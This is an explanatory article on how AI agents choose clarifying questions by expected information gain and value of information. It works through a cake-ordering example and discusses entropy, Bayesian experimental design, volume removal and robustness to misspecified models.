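# Choosing which question an AI agent should ask: expected information gain and the heuristics used in its place

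## An agent that does not know what its user wants

An AI agent is a program, now usually built around a large language model, that carries out tasks for a person, such as searching the literature or booking travel. People often give agents incomplete requests. The agent can guess the missing details or ask the user about them before it acts. Users have limited patience for questions, so designers need a rule for choosing which one to ask.

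One rule from the statistics of experiments ranks questions by *expected information gain*, which is how much, on average, the agent expects an answer to reduce its uncertainty about what the user wants. The best question can't be computed exactly in open-ended conversation, so designers use substitutes. They estimate the gain from samples, score each detail by multiplying its uncertainty by its importance, let a language model choose the question, or train a model to ask.

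### How requests fall short

For two weeks, three junior researchers in electrical engineering, computer science and construction science used a deep research agent, a system that searches for sources and writes a long report with citations. In *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026) compared the first and last queries in conversations where a researcher rewrote the query after reading an answer. In 176 of 203 cases, the last query contained information that the first one lacked. The researchers most often added the scope of the question, such as a time period or a population (45% of the 176), followed by precise technical terms (37%) and preferences about the answer, such as the criteria for a comparison (33%). The sample is small and contains only requests that people felt a need to repair, so it doesn't show how often requests in general lack such information.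 Some of the researchers may also have worked out what they wanted only by reading the first answer.

Agents seldom notice such gaps. Wen and colleagues removed these kinds of details from the queries in three benchmarks and gave the results to three research agents without warning them that anything might be missing. Most often, the agents answered as though the query were complete. When they did notice a gap, they usually stated an assumption and carried on without asking. The answers met fewer of the original query's requirements, but their citations supported their claims about as well as before, so a user could receive a well-sourced report on the wrong question. In three of four conditions, runs with stated assumptions lost more quality than runs that missed the gap, perhaps because agents notice the gaps that are hardest to fill by guessing.

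Li, Wu and Meng (2026) found in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* that models told to ask clarifying questions either asked about every query or asked questions too vague to recover the missing information.

*Proactive Agents for Multi-Turn Text-to-Image Generation Under Uncertainty* (Hahn, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) describes agents that question a user before drawing a picture. It distinguishes ambiguous prompts, which have more than one meaning, from underspecified prompts, which have a clear meaning but too little detail. For example, "Image of a rabbit near a cat" is clear but doesn't specify how the two animals sit or what surrounds them. The mathematics is the same in both cases because several different goals fit the same words.

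### Belief and updating

Suppose a user asks an agent to "order a cake for Saturday's party". The agent cannot directly observe what the user wants, which we call the *hidden goal*, θ. It can ask a question q, the user gives an answer y, and both are added to the conversation so far, h. Eventually the agent stops asking and places the order. A real goal might also include details such as the candles and delivery time, but in this example it covers only whether the cake must be nut-free and which of four flavours the user wants (chocolate, vanilla, lemon or strawberry), which gives eight possible goals.

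The agent's *belief* is a probability distribution over the possible goals, given the conversation so far:

p(θ | h)

The agent's belief before it asks its first question is the *prior*. Here the prior probability is 0.1 that the party needs a nut-free cake and 0.25 for each flavour. The nut-free requirement and the flavour are independent, meaning that learning about one does not change the probabilities for the other. Each of the four nut-free goals therefore has probability 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.025, and each of the four ordinary goals has probability 0.9 × 0.25 = 0.225.

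Working systems often get these probabilities from a language model. Hahn and colleagues had one read the user's prompt and write out probabilities for what the picture might contain. In their example, the prompt described a homemade breakfast on a wooden table. The model gave a 9% probability that the cuisine was American and a 35% probability that the picture would include a fork, which the user had not mentioned.

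To learn from an answer, the agent also needs an *answer model*:

p(y | θ, q)

This is the probability that a user with goal θ gives answer y to question q. The cake example has three possible questions.

| Question | Possible answers | Answer model |
|---|---|---|
| "Which flavour would you like?" | The four flavours | The user names the flavour in θ with probability 1 |
| "Does any guest have a nut allergy?" | Yes, no | "Yes" with probability 1 if θ includes a nut-free cake, otherwise "no" with probability 1 |
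| "Will it be a fun party?" | Yes, no | Each with probability 0.5, whatever θ is |

When the answer arrives, Bayes' rule turns the old belief into a new one:

p(θ | h, q, y) = p(y | θ, q) p(θ | h) / Σ p(y | θ′, q) p(θ′ | h)

The sum in the denominator runs over every possible goal θ′. The agent multiplies the probability of each goal by the probability that a user with that goal would have given this answer, then divides by the total so that the new probabilities add up to 1. This form of the rule assumes that, given the goal and the question, the answer does not depend on the earlier conversation.

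If the agent asks about the flavour and the user answers "lemon", the probabilities of the six goals with other flavours drop to zero. The two lemon goals had probabilities of 0.025 and 0.225. Dividing each by their sum, 0.25, gives 0.1 for a nut-free lemon cake and 0.9 for an ordinary one. The agent has learned the flavour but nothing about the allergy. If it instead asks about the party and the user answers "yes", it multiplies all eight probabilities by 0.5 and then divides them by 0.5. This leaves them unchanged, even though the agent could not have predicted the answer.

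Answers can also be partly reliable. Suppose the host instead remembers a guest's allergy only 80% of the time, and never reports one that does not exist. A "no" could then mean a forgotten allergy, with probability 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02, or no allergy, with probability 0.9. The chance that the party needs a nut-free cake falls from 10% to 0.02 / 0.92, or about 2.2%. An agent that treated the host as infallible would compute zero, because a mistake in the answer model leads to a mistaken belief even when the agent applies Bayes' rule correctly.

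### Measuring uncertainty in bits

Comparing questions calls for a single number that measures how uncertain a belief is. Shannon (1948), in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, supplied one for another purpose, the design of telegraph and telephone systems, where the receiver does not know in advance which message the sender will choose. The *entropy* of a probability distribution is

H[p(θ)] = −Σ p(θ) log₂ p(θ)

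Entropy is measured in *bits* when the logarithm is to base 2. Shannon credits the word, short for "binary digit", to J. W. Tukey. For an outcome with probability p, −log₂ p is large if the outcome is improbable and zero if it is certain, and entropy is the average of this quantity over the outcomes.

A fair coin has two outcomes, each with a probability of 0.5 and a surprise of 1 bit. Each contributes 0.5 × 1, so the entropy is 1 bit. If a coin lands heads 90% of the time, tails has a surprise of 3.32 bits but a probability of only 0.1, so it contributes 0.332 bits. Heads contributes 0.9 × 0.152, or 0.137 bits. The total is 0.469 bits, less than half the entropy of the fair coin. In *Information Theory, Inference, and Learning Algorithms*, MacKay plots the entropy for two outcomes. The curve rises from zero, where one outcome is impossible, to 1 bit at even odds, then falls back to zero,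 where that outcome is certain.

Other formulas would also give zero for certainty and a maximum for even odds. Shannon justified this one with three requirements. The measure should vary continuously with the probabilities. When outcomes are equally likely, it should grow with their number. When one choice is split into two successive choices, the total should stay the same, with the second choice weighted by how often it arises. Shannon proved that only the entropy formula meets all three, up to the choice of unit, but he did not rely on the proof and wrote that the real justification would lie in the definition's consequences.

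The last requirement lets us add the entropies of the cake's two independent parts, the allergy and the flavour. The allergy has the same probabilities as the 90/10 coin, so its entropy is 0.469 bits. The four equally likely flavours have an entropy of log₂ 4 = 2 bits, so the agent's total uncertainty about the goal is 2.469 bits. If the two parts were related, for instance if families with an allergy tended to order lemon, the total would be smaller than the sum, because an answer about one part would give some information about the other.

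Only probabilities enter the formula. Shannon set the meaning of messages aside on purpose, as irrelevant to the engineering problem. The allergy's 0.469 bits would be the same if the one-in-ten possibility were a wish for blue candles. To the person giving the party the difference is large, and the example therefore needs a second set of numbers. A *loss* measures how bad a result is for the user:

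- a cake of the wrong flavour costs 1;
- nuts served to an allergic guest cost 100;
- a nut-free cake that nobody needed, which is dearer and less good, costs 5.

The losses add up when a cake has more than one fault. In this example, every ordinary cake contains nuts. These numbers matter for a rival method that chooses questions by how much the answer improves the final order, but they do not affect entropy or expected information gain.

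### From experiments to conversations

In 1956 the statistician Dennis Lindley applied Shannon's measure to scientific experiments, proposing to value each one by the information it provides about an unknown quantity. That amount depends on what the experimenter already knew, so the measure requires a prior. Lindley used it to compare and design experiments whose object is "not to reach decisions but rather to gain knowledge about the world". An agent that orders cakes must reach a decision, and much of the dispute over the rule stems from this difference.

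Statisticians call this approach Bayesian experimental design, and it applies directly to conversation. The question replaces the experimenter's settings, the answer replaces the result, and the user's goal replaces the unknown quantity. *Modern Bayesian Experimental Design* (Rainforth, Foster and colleagues, 2023) lists uses in psychology, physics, neuroscience and engineering. It also describes the adaptive form that a conversation needs: choose an experiment, observe the result, update the belief, and choose the next experiment from the new belief. The idea appeared in several fields at different times. Paninski (2005) found it in statistics, computer vision and machine learning, and called the literature "wide and somewhat scattered".

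MacKay's *Information-based objective functions for active data selection* (1992) considers a machine learning program that chooses its own training data. It derives three criteria for the most informative measurement, depending on what the learner needs information about. All three assume that the set of hypotheses is correct, which MacKay warned "may prove to be their main weakness". The agent in the cake example has the same weakness. Bayes' rule only moves probability among the eight goals on its list, so if the user wants a vegan cake, which is not on the list, no answer about flavour or nuts can raise the probability of that goal.

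These systems traditionally chose from a fixed set of questions. A language model can write new ones to suit the conversation. It can also simulate a user with a given goal, which provides an answer model for questions that nobody foresaw. In the earliest such work, *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (2023), a prompt tells a model to question the user, and the model chooses what to ask based on the earlier answers, without any calculation. Two months later, *Active Preference Inference using Language Models and Probabilistic Reasoning* (2023) returned to entropy for the task of identifying which of ten products a shopper wanted. A system that picked questions by entropy reduction did better after three questions than two comparison systems did after four.

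*APRICOT* (2024) uses expected information gain to choose a robot planner's questions. Its language model compares pairs of preferences that the user might hold and writes yes-or-no questions to tell them apart. A model then role-plays a user with each preference to estimate how likely a "yes" would be, and the robot asks the question with the largest expected gain. *BED-LLM* (Choudhury, Williamson and colleagues, 2025) gives the approach a general form for conversations of many turns and traces it to Lindley and MacKay.

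These systems all choose questions during the conversation. In 2026, researchers turned to training. In *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) train a separate model to ask questions on behalf of an agent that uses software tools. The researchers know the user's true goal during training, and they reward each question by how much a simulated user's reply raises the model's own estimate of the probability of that goal.

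## Expected information gain and the case for it

The agent can't know how much a reply will lower its uncertainty until the user gives it. But it can list the possible answers, calculate the entropy that would remain after each, and average those entropies, weighting each by the probability of its answer. A question's expected information gain is the agent's current entropy minus that average.

### Two ways to compute the gain

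In symbols, the expected information gain of a question q is

EIG(q) = H[p(θ | h)] − Σ p(y | h, q) H[p(θ | h, q, y)]

The sum runs over the possible answers y. The agent finds the probability of an answer, p(y | h, q), by multiplying the probability of each goal by the probability that a user with that goal would give the answer, then adding the products.

In the cake example, the agent starts with 2.469 bits of entropy, of which 2 concern the flavour and 0.469 the allergy. The flavour question gains 2 bits because any answer leaves only the allergy uncertain. The allergy question gains 0.469 bits because either answer leaves only the flavour uncertain. "Will it be a fun party?" gains nothing because the answer doesn't change the agent's belief. An agent that follows the rule therefore asks about the flavour.

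A second formula gives the same number by starting from the answers:

EIG(q) = H[p(y | h, q)] − Σ p(θ | h) H[p(y | θ, q)]

The first term, the *answer entropy*, measures how uncertain the agent is about the user's answer. The second term, a sum over goals, measures how uncertain the agent would still be about the answer, on average, if it already knew the goal. For the flavour question, the answer entropy is 2 bits and knowing the goal makes the answer predictable, so the second term is zero and the expected information gain is 2 bits. For the party question, both terms are 1 bit, so the gain is zero.

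The two formulas agree because there are two ways to write the probability that a goal and an answer occur together. It is the probability of the answer times the probability of the goal given that answer, and it is also the probability of the goal times the probability of the answer given that goal. Setting the two products equal and rearranging (with h and q left out for brevity) gives

p(θ | y) / p(θ) = p(y | θ) / p(y)

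Taking the base-2 logarithm of both sides and averaging over every pair of goal and answer, weighted by probability, turns the left side into the first formula and the right side into the second. For example, the answer "lemon" raises the probability of an ordinary lemon cake from 0.225 to 0.9, a factor of 4. Knowing that the user wants an ordinary lemon cake raises the probability of the answer "lemon" from 0.25 to 1, also a factor of 4, so the logarithm is 2 bits either way. Information theorists call the average the *mutual information* between goal and answer.

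The second formula is often more practical because a question may have only a few answers, while the goals behind them are too many to list. BED-LLM (Choudhury et al.) uses it for this reason. The formula also handles unreliable answers without extra work. If the host remembers a guest's allergy only 80% of the time, the agent expects a "yes" with probability 0.08, which gives an answer entropy of 0.402 bits. When a guest is allergic, the host's answer still has an entropy of 0.722 bits. A tenth of hosts have an allergic guest, so the agent subtracts 0.072 bits. The expected information gain of the allergy question is then 0.330 bits, compared with 0.469 bits if the host never forgets.

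### When an answer leaves the agent less certain

Suppose the agent already knows the flavour and asks "Does anyone have dietary restrictions?", which is vaguer than the question about nuts. A host says yes 90% of the time if a guest has an allergy and 10% of the time otherwise, perhaps because a guest is vegetarian. The agent therefore expects a "yes" with probability 0.18. A "yes" raises the probability of an allergy from 10% to 50% and the entropy from 0.469 bits to 1 bit. A "no" lowers the probability to 1.2% and the entropy to 0.095 bits. The average entropy after the answer is 0.258 bits, so the question has an expected gain of 0.211 bits even though a "yes" more than doubles the agent's uncertainty.

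On average, an answer can never increase the agent's uncertainty, provided the agent computes the average from its own belief and answer model. The present probability of an allergy, 10%, is the weighted average of the two later probabilities, 50% and 1.2%. The entropy curve is concave, shaped like an arch, so the average height of two points on it is lower than the curve's height at their average position. According to *Designing Test Information and Test Information in Design* (2019), the statistician Morris DeGroot showed in 1962 that the expected drop in a measure of uncertainty is never negative, whatever the prior and the experiment, if and only if the measure is concave. For entropy, the expected drop is zero only when the goal and the answer are independent, as *Optimal experimental design* (2024) notes. They are independent in the party question.

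The alarming "yes" is informative even though it leaves the agent less certain. DeGroot argues in *Changes in Utility as Information* that an observation that spreads out a belief is just as informative as one that narrows it, because it shows that the earlier belief may have been concentrated in the wrong place. Relative entropy captures this by measuring how far the belief has moved, in whatever direction. In the example, it is 0.737 bits for the "yes" and 0.096 bits for the "no", and its average is 0.211 bits, the same as the average reduction in entropy. *Information Theory and Statistics* (2015) explains that, in general, every observation brings some information, even if it increases uncertainty, and that the two measures have the same expected value. A designer can therefore use either one to choose a question, but checking afterwards whether each answer lowered the entropy will sometimes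 mark a useful question as a failure.

### Why an unpredictable answer is not enough

Under the *noiseless-answer assumption*, the goal fully determines the answer, so the second term is zero and expected information gain equals answer entropy. An agent can then skip the subtraction and ask the question with the least predictable answer. Guessing games come close to meeting this assumption. *Learning to Ask Informative Questions* (Mazzaccara, Testoni and Bernardi, 2024) studies a version of 20 Questions in which one player picks an item from a list of eight and the other asks yes-or-no questions. If the items are equally likely and the answers are reliable, the best question splits the list in half and gains 1 bit. The assumption can fail even here, since a player who has picked a dinosaur may not know how to answer "Is it living?"

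Outside such games the two quantities can be far apart. Choudhury and colleagues illustrate this with a game of guessing a famous person. "Is this person European?" has an answer entropy of 0.97 bits, and only 0.17 would remain if the agent knew who the person was, so the gain is 0.80. "Does this person prefer thrash metal over death metal?" has nearly the same answer entropy, 0.89 bits, but 0.88 would remain, because knowing that the person is Barack Obama hardly settles the matter. The gain is 0.01 bits. (The numbers are made up for the illustration. Experiments with language models that rank questions by answer entropy belong to a later section.)

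Robotics researchers used a score with this flaw for years. A robot can learn how a person wants it to move by showing two possible movements and asking which is better. A popular way to choose the pair was *volume removal*, which aims to rule out as many hypotheses about the person's preferences as possible. Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019) proved in *Asking Easy Questions* that showing the same movement twice achieves the highest possible score. The score equals 1 − Σ p(y)², where p(y) is the predicted probability of each answer, so it depends only on how evenly the robot expects the answers to fall. A person shown two identical movements picks each with probability 0.5, which gives a score of 0.5, the maximum for two options.

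A useful question can reach the same score. Bıyık and colleagues compare the identical pair with a pair for which half of the possible preferences make the first movement the certain choice and the other half make the second movement certain. Both pairs score 0.5 on volume removal. Their expected information gains are zero and 1 bit. The same formulas give these values for the cake:

| Question | Answer entropy (bits) | Volume removal | Expected information gain (bits) |
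|---|---|---|---|
| "Which flavour would you like?" | 2 | 0.75 | 2 |
| "Does any guest have a nut allergy?" | 0.469 | 0.18 | 0.469 |
| "Will it be a fun party?" | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |

An agent that ranks questions by answer entropy or volume removal asks about the party before the allergy once it knows the flavour. Worse, if the host's replies are equally random each time, the party question keeps the same score no matter how often the agent asks it.

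Volume removal had nevertheless worked well in practice. Bıyık and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of the optimisation, because the search for the best pair usually stopped at a local optimum before it found the useless global one. Even so, the pairs it found were often hard to tell apart. In their opening example, a robot that knows only that the preferred speed is between 0 and 10 metres per second asks whether the user would rather have 4.9 or 5.1. In their user study, 15 people answered questions about two simulated tasks and 12 people answered questions about a physical robot arm. Each person saw 15 questions chosen by each method, in random order. Participants rated the information gain questions as easier in all three tasks, and in the two simulated tasks they also preferred the behaviour the robot learned from them. *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human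 Feedback* (2020) reports that with information gain, simulated users gave fewer wrong answers, especially to the early questions, and the robot learned faster.

Information gain selects easier questions because the second term of the formula subtracts the user's own uncertainty about what to answer. This works only as well as the answer model predicts that uncertainty, as Bıyık and colleagues acknowledge. If the model assumes that people can distinguish 4.9 from 5.1 metres per second, information gain will favour the same bad question.

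### The argument for the rule

The case for always asking the question with the largest expected information gain rests on six premises:

1. What the agent lacks is knowledge of the user's goal.
2. The agent's belief and its answer model are correct.
3. Entropy is the right measure of uncertainty about the goal.
4. All errors about the goal matter alike.
5. All questions cost the user the same.
6. The agent need consider only the next answer.

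If these assumptions all hold, the agent should ask the question with the largest expected information gain. Uncertainty about the goal is then the only obstacle to a good result, entropy measures that uncertainty, and this question is expected to leave the least of it. The conclusion no longer follows when stakes or costs are unequal, or when the agent has several questions to plan. Later sections cover those cases.

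The premise about the goal depends on what the designer includes in θ. Suppose the goal also included the colour of the candles, with eight equally likely colours. A question about candle colour would then gain 3 bits, and the agent would ask it before asking about flavour, even if the bakery sells no candles. In statistics, *On the Sample Information About Parameter and Prediction* (Ebrahimi, Soofi and Soyer, 2010) compares the information that data give about a model's hidden parameter with the information they give about the next observation. The best experiment for learning the parameter may not be the best for predicting the next observation. An agent that only needs to predict which order will please the user may likewise waste questions on learning everything the user wants.

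### Why entropy?

Shannon's three requirements single out entropy as a measure of uncertainty, but they concern messages and choices in general and don't establish that an agent should use entropy to choose its questions. Statisticians have offered two arguments that it should.

One argument for expected information gain is based on its mathematical properties. Ebrahimi and colleagues list the properties of Lindley's measure, which is the expected information gain from an experiment. It is never negative, and it is additive, meaning that the gain from two answers equals the gain from the first plus the expected further gain from the second. In the cake example, the agent gains 2.469 bits from the flavour and allergy questions together, in either order. The measure also has diminishing returns. If the answers are independent once the goal is fixed, an answer adds no more after earlier answers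 than it would have added alone. Asking the forgetful host about allergies gains 0.330 bits the first time. Asking again gains another 0.102 bits on average, if the host has a fresh 80% chance of remembering. If a host who has forgotten once is more likely to forget again, the second question gains less than that.

A designer would want these properties, but they don't establish that entropy is the only suitable measure. DeGroot notes that Lindley and others had taken additivity to characterise Shannon's measure, and proves that additivity holds for every measure in a much larger family. Any decision that depends on the unknown quantity defines a measure in this family, namely how much the expected utility of the best choice rises after an observation, and entropy is the measure defined by one particular decision.

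That decision is the basis of the other argument. Bernardo (1979), in *Expected Information as Expected Utility*, starts from a difficulty with the usual theory, which tells a scientist to pick the experiment with the highest expected utility. Scientists seldom have a clear idea of what their results are worth. Bernardo therefore treats the scientist's task as reporting a probability distribution for the unknown quantity, and asks how to score such a report once the truth is known. The score has to meet three conditions:

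- It is *strictly proper*, which means that people who want the highest expected score do best by reporting exactly what they believe.
- It is *local*, which means that it depends only on the probability that the report gave to the true value.
- It varies smoothly with the report.

Bernardo showed that every such score has the form A log q(θ) + B(θ), where q(θ) is the reported probability of the true value θ. The constant A and the function B do not affect which experiment is best, so the score can be simplified to log q(θ). The expected improvement in this score is the expected information gain.

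In the cake example, the agent reports a probability of 0.25 for each flavour before asking, so it scores log₂ 0.25, or −2, whichever is right. After the answer, it reports 1 for the right flavour and scores 0. The improvement of 2 equals the information gain in bits. The score also rewards honesty. In the allergy example, an agent that believes there is a 10% chance of an allergy and reports 10% expects to score −0.469. If it exaggerates its confidence and reports 1%, it expects −0.677, because the heavy penalty if there is an allergy outweighs the slightly better score if there isn't.

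Of the three conditions, locality is the hardest to defend. *Expected Information as Expected Utility*, a later essay that borrows Bernardo's title, admires the proof but concedes that locality is "not as easy to motivate as properness". Locality is a strong condition for an agent that has to act. Suppose the user wants a nut-free lemon cake, and two agents each give that goal a probability of 0.7. One puts the remaining 0.3 on a nut-free chocolate cake, the other on an ordinary lemon cake. A local score rates the two reports equally, although the first agent risks the wrong flavour and the second risks serving nuts to an allergic guest. The derivation of the logarithmic score therefore already assumes that all errors matter equally.

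DeGroot's family includes measures that rank questions differently from entropy. If the agent scores 1 for guessing the goal correctly and 0 otherwise, the value of information is how much it raises the probability that the agent's best guess is right. In the earlier example, the agent knows the flavour and asks about dietary restrictions. Its best guess before asking is "no allergy", which is right 90% of the time. A "no" leaves that guess unchanged, and a "yes" makes the two possibilities equally likely, so the agent can do no better than keep its guess. It is still right 90% of the time overall, so the question is worth nothing by this measure, although it is worth 0.211 bits by entropy. DeGroot concludes that choosing a measure of information amounts to choosing a utility function for some decision, even if the person choosing never states one.

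The logarithmic score is therefore a good default for someone who wants an accurate belief and can't say what it will be used for. Vassend (2017), in *Goals and the Informativeness of Prior Probabilities*, argues that how informative a piece of evidence is depends on whether the aim is to learn the truth or to rank actions by their expected utility. *Bayesian Adaptive Exploration* traces how Lindley's 1956 proposal became part of a general theory, set out in his 1972 review, in which entropy is one possible utility. An agent ordering a cake knows what the belief is for, which weakens Bernardo's reason for ignoring the consequences.

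### How many questions the goal requires

Entropy also limits how quickly an agent can learn the goal by any method. A yes-or-no answer has an entropy of at most 1 bit, so it provides at most 1 bit of information on average. To become certain of the goal, the agent must remove all of the goal's entropy. Because the gains from successive answers add up, this takes on average at least as many yes-or-no questions as the goal has bits of entropy, which is 2.469 for the cake.

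No set of questions averages exactly 2.469, but the best one for these probabilities comes close, at 2.525. The agent first asks whether the user wants an ordinary cake that is either chocolate or vanilla. If the answer is yes, one more question settles which. If it is no, the agent asks about ordinary lemon, then ordinary strawberry, then works through the four nut-free cakes. Few people would enjoy being questioned this way. An agent that picks the question with the largest expected gain at each step instead halves the set of flavours twice and then asks about the allergy, which always takes three questions. This difference suggests that planning ahead can help.

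The bound supports using entropy because it does not depend on a choice of score. However, it applies only to an agent that must identify the goal with certainty through yes-or-no questions. An agent that asks "Which flavour would you like?" gains 2 bits from one question, and it may be able to place a good order long before it has settled every detail.

### When the belief is wrong

Now suppose the agent is wrongly certain that no guest has an allergy, perhaps because the language model that wrote its list of goals left allergies out. The entropy is then zero, so the allergy question has zero expected gain and ranks level with the question about the fun party. The calculation doesn't reveal the mistake, and the agent won't discover it from an answer because it doesn't ask the question. Overconfidence short of certainty has almost the same effect. If the agent assigns an allergy a probability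 of 0.1%, the question's expected gain is 0.011 bits.

Choudhury and colleagues find that language models asked for hypotheses are typically "heavily overconfident on a small number" of them, even with careful prompting. As the conversation gets longer, the models also generate hypotheses that contradict what the user has already said.

An error in the answer model does a different kind of damage, because it can leave the agent certain of something false. An agent that believes the forgetful host is infallible values the allergy question at 0.469 bits instead of 0.330. This overestimate does little harm on its own, but in 2% of all parties the host mistakenly answers "no" and the agent is certain the answer is true. The logarithmic score gives a false certainty an infinite penalty, so by Bernardo's own standard this agent would have done better not to ask. Questions are guaranteed not to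 hurt on average only if the model is correct.

Chi, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *CLARINET*, saw beliefs deteriorate in this way. Their system asks clarifying questions to help people find a half-remembered book among 1,877 documents, with a language model playing the user. In one test, the system asked random questions and updated its belief by Bayes' rule after each answer. The right book's average rank worsened as the system asked more questions. Chi and colleagues attribute this mainly to compounding errors, since one inaccurate or misread answer can shift the belief so far that later answers don't correct it. Results were much better when a language model instead condensed the conversation into a new search query after each answer. Because the questions were random, the test shows a failure of updating rather than question choice, but errors in the belief would also affect any rule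 that uses it to choose questions.

### What the theory of misspecified experiments adds

A model is *misspecified* when none of the possibilities it allows matches the real process. Expected information gain is especially vulnerable to misspecification because it uses the answer model both to predict the answers and to compute the belief that each would produce. *Characterizing the robustness of Bayesian adaptive experimental designs to active learning bias* (Sloman, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 2022) measured this effect in simulations, comparing a learner that always chose the most informative observation with one that drew observations at random from the situations it would later have to predict.

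In the simplest case, the learner fits a curve to noisy points. When the assumed family of curves included the true one, choosing informative points led to good predictions faster than random sampling. When the truth was a parabola and the learner assumed a straight line, informative choices led to worse predictions than random ones, even after 100 observations. A correct model has the right shape, so it can fill in regions that weren't sampled, but a straight line fitted to a narrow or lopsided selection of points can be badly wrong everywhere else.

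A second experiment is closer to an agent learning what a user wants. The learner chose from a set of 200 gambles, in which people could win or lose money, and asked simulated people whether they would accept them. It assumed that people weigh outcomes by their probabilities, as expected utility theory says, but the simulated people followed cumulative prospect theory, which describes real choices better. Again, picking the most informative gambles produced worse predictions than picking at random, and the gap tended to widen as the simulated people's choices departed further from the assumed theory.

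An agent ordering a cake differs from both learners because it has one decision to make and doesn't need to predict the user's answers to every question it might have asked. The result applies more directly to an assistant that builds a lasting model of someone's preferences and relies on it in new situations. Sloman and colleagues also say that their conclusions rest on simulations and that they have yet to prove theorems.

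Tang, Sloman and Kaski (2025), in *Representative, Informative, and De-Amplifying*, supply some of the missing theory. They split the squared error of a learner's predictions into three parts:

- the error that even the best model in the assumed family would make;
- the distance between that best model and the one the learner actually reached;
- an interaction between the two, which can be positive or negative.

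Suppose the true value is 10, the best available model predicts 8, and the learner predicts 7. The squared error of 9 consists of 4 from the best model's error, 1 from the learner's distance from the best model, and 4 from the interaction between the two. If the learner predicts 9 instead, it is just as far from the best model, but the interaction is −4 and the total error falls to 1. Good data for a misspecified model therefore push the learner in the direction opposite to the best model's error. They also resemble the cases the learner will face later. Expected information gain has no term for either property.

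### Proposed remedies

The easiest precaution is to assume that answers are less reliable than they seem. When Sloman and colleagues raised the assumed noise in the curve-fitting task tenfold, the disadvantage of informative sampling disappeared. They then kept the old choice of observations and changed only the noise that the learner assumed when it updated. The improvement was nearly the same, so most of it came from more cautious conclusions rather than better questions. Assuming more noise does mean that the learner needs more data to reach any conclusion. Sloman and colleagues also suggest testing the model for misspecification and mixing in some exploratory observations that the model doesn't rate as informative. Tang and colleagues add two terms to the score, one for how representative an observation is and one for whether it counteracts the model's error. In their experiments, the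 combined score did better than scores that aimed only at informative data, only at representative data, or at both.

Other researchers change the rule for updating beliefs as well as the score. *Robust Experimental Design via Generalised Bayesian Inference* (2025) replaces the answer model with a loss function and derives a matching "Gibbs expected information gain". The method performs about as well as the standard one when the model is right, and tends to do better when it is wrong. Abdulsamad, Iqbal and colleagues (2026), in *Maximin Robust Bayesian Experimental Design*, set up a game against an adversary. The experimenter chooses how to experiment, and the adversary then picks the real process that makes the experiment least informative, within a fixed distance of the experimenter's model. The best response is to raise each answer's probability to a power α between 0 and 1 before applying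 Bayes' rule:

p(θ | y) ∝ p(θ) p(y | θ)^α

At α = 1 this is the ordinary rule, and as α approaches 0 the agent learns almost nothing from answers. With α = 0.5, a "no" from the forgetful host lowers the probability of an allergy from 10% to 4.7%, whereas the ordinary rule lowers it to 2.2%. The experimenter has to choose α in advance, based on how far they trust the model.

This protects against a model that is somewhat wrong. It can't help an agent that is certain there is no allergy, because a prior probability of zero stays at zero when multiplied by anything. The adversary has the same limit, because the distance that Abdulsamad and colleagues use becomes infinite if the real process includes something the model rules out. Only a change to the prior can bring the missing goal back. If the agent gives an allergy a probability of 1%, a reliable "yes" is enough to correct it. But the expected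 information gain from asking about an allergy is still only 0.081 bits, so an agent allowed few questions may never ask.

BED-LLM changes the prior more drastically. It prompts the language model for varied batches of hypotheses, discards those that conflict with earlier answers, and gives the rest equal probability. This counters overconfidence among the goals the model lists, but it also throws away any information in the model's own probabilities about which of those goals are common. With equal weight on all eight cakes, the agent would put the chance of an allergy at one half and rate the allergy question at 1 bit, more than twice its value at the true 10%.

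## Why the most informative question may not be the most useful

The argument for expected information gain assumes that all errors about the goal matter equally and that all questions burden the user equally. The cake example violates the first assumption. Serving nuts to an allergic guest carries a loss of 100 and choosing the wrong flavour a loss of 1, yet an agent following the rule asks about the flavour first. An alternative rule ranks questions by their *value of information*, which is how much the agent expects the answer to improve its final action.

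The rule comes from decision theory. Raiffa and Schlaifer's *Applied Statistical Decision Theory* (1961, reissued in 2000) applied utility and subjective probability to the economics of sampling, where someone must decide whether more data would be worth the cost of collecting it. Ronald Howard's article *Information Value Theory* followed in 1966.

### Value instead of bits

Let U(θ, a) be the utility of action a to a user with goal θ. In the cake example, utility is the loss with a minus sign. If the agent acts now, the best it can expect is

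V(h) = max_a Σ p(θ | h) U(θ, a)

The value of information of a question q is

VoI(q) = Σ p(y | h, q) V(h, q, y) − V(h)

For each possible answer, the agent finds the best action given what it would then believe. It averages the expected utilities of these actions, weighted by the probability of each answer, and subtracts the expected utility of acting now.

The agent therefore has to work out what it would order without asking anything. An ordinary cake has a 10% chance of costing 100, an expected loss of 10. A nut-free cake has a 90% chance of being unnecessary, which costs 5, so its expected loss is 4.5. The agent orders a nut-free cake and guesses the flavour. The guess is wrong three times in four and adds 0.75, for a total of 5.25. A reliable answer about the allergy removes the 4.5, and an answer about the flavour removes the 0.75. If each question costs the user 1, only the allergy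 question is worth asking:

| Question | Expected information gain (bits) | Value of information | Value minus cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Which flavour would you like?" | 2 | 0.75 | −0.25 |
| "Does any guest have a nut allergy?" | 0.469 | 4.5 | 3.5 |
| "Will it be a fun party?" | 0 | 0 | −1 |

Asking only about the flavour leaves the agent with less uncertainty than asking only about the allergy (0.469 bits rather than 2 bits), but a higher expected loss (4.5 rather than 0.75).

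The two measures also respond differently when the probability of an allergy changes:

| Probability of an allergy | Information gain of the allergy question (bits) | Value of the allergy question |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.081 | 1 |
| 4.8% | 0.276 | 4.76 |
| 10% | 0.469 | 4.5 |
| 50% | 1 | 2.5 |
| 80% | 0.722 | 1 |

Information gain from the allergy question peaks when the chance of an allergy is 50%, because the agent is then least sure of the answer. But it has little doubt about what to order, since a nut-free cake is much safer. The question is most valuable when the chance is one in 21, or about 4.8%, because the two kinds of cake then have the same expected loss and the agent is least sure which to order. At 1%, the allergy question gains only 0.081 bits but is still worth more than the flavour question.

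A question is worth nothing if the same action is best whatever the answer. For example, the question about candle colour is worth nothing if the bakery sells no candles. Like information gain, the value of information is never negative if the agent's belief and answer model are correct, because the agent can always ignore the answer.

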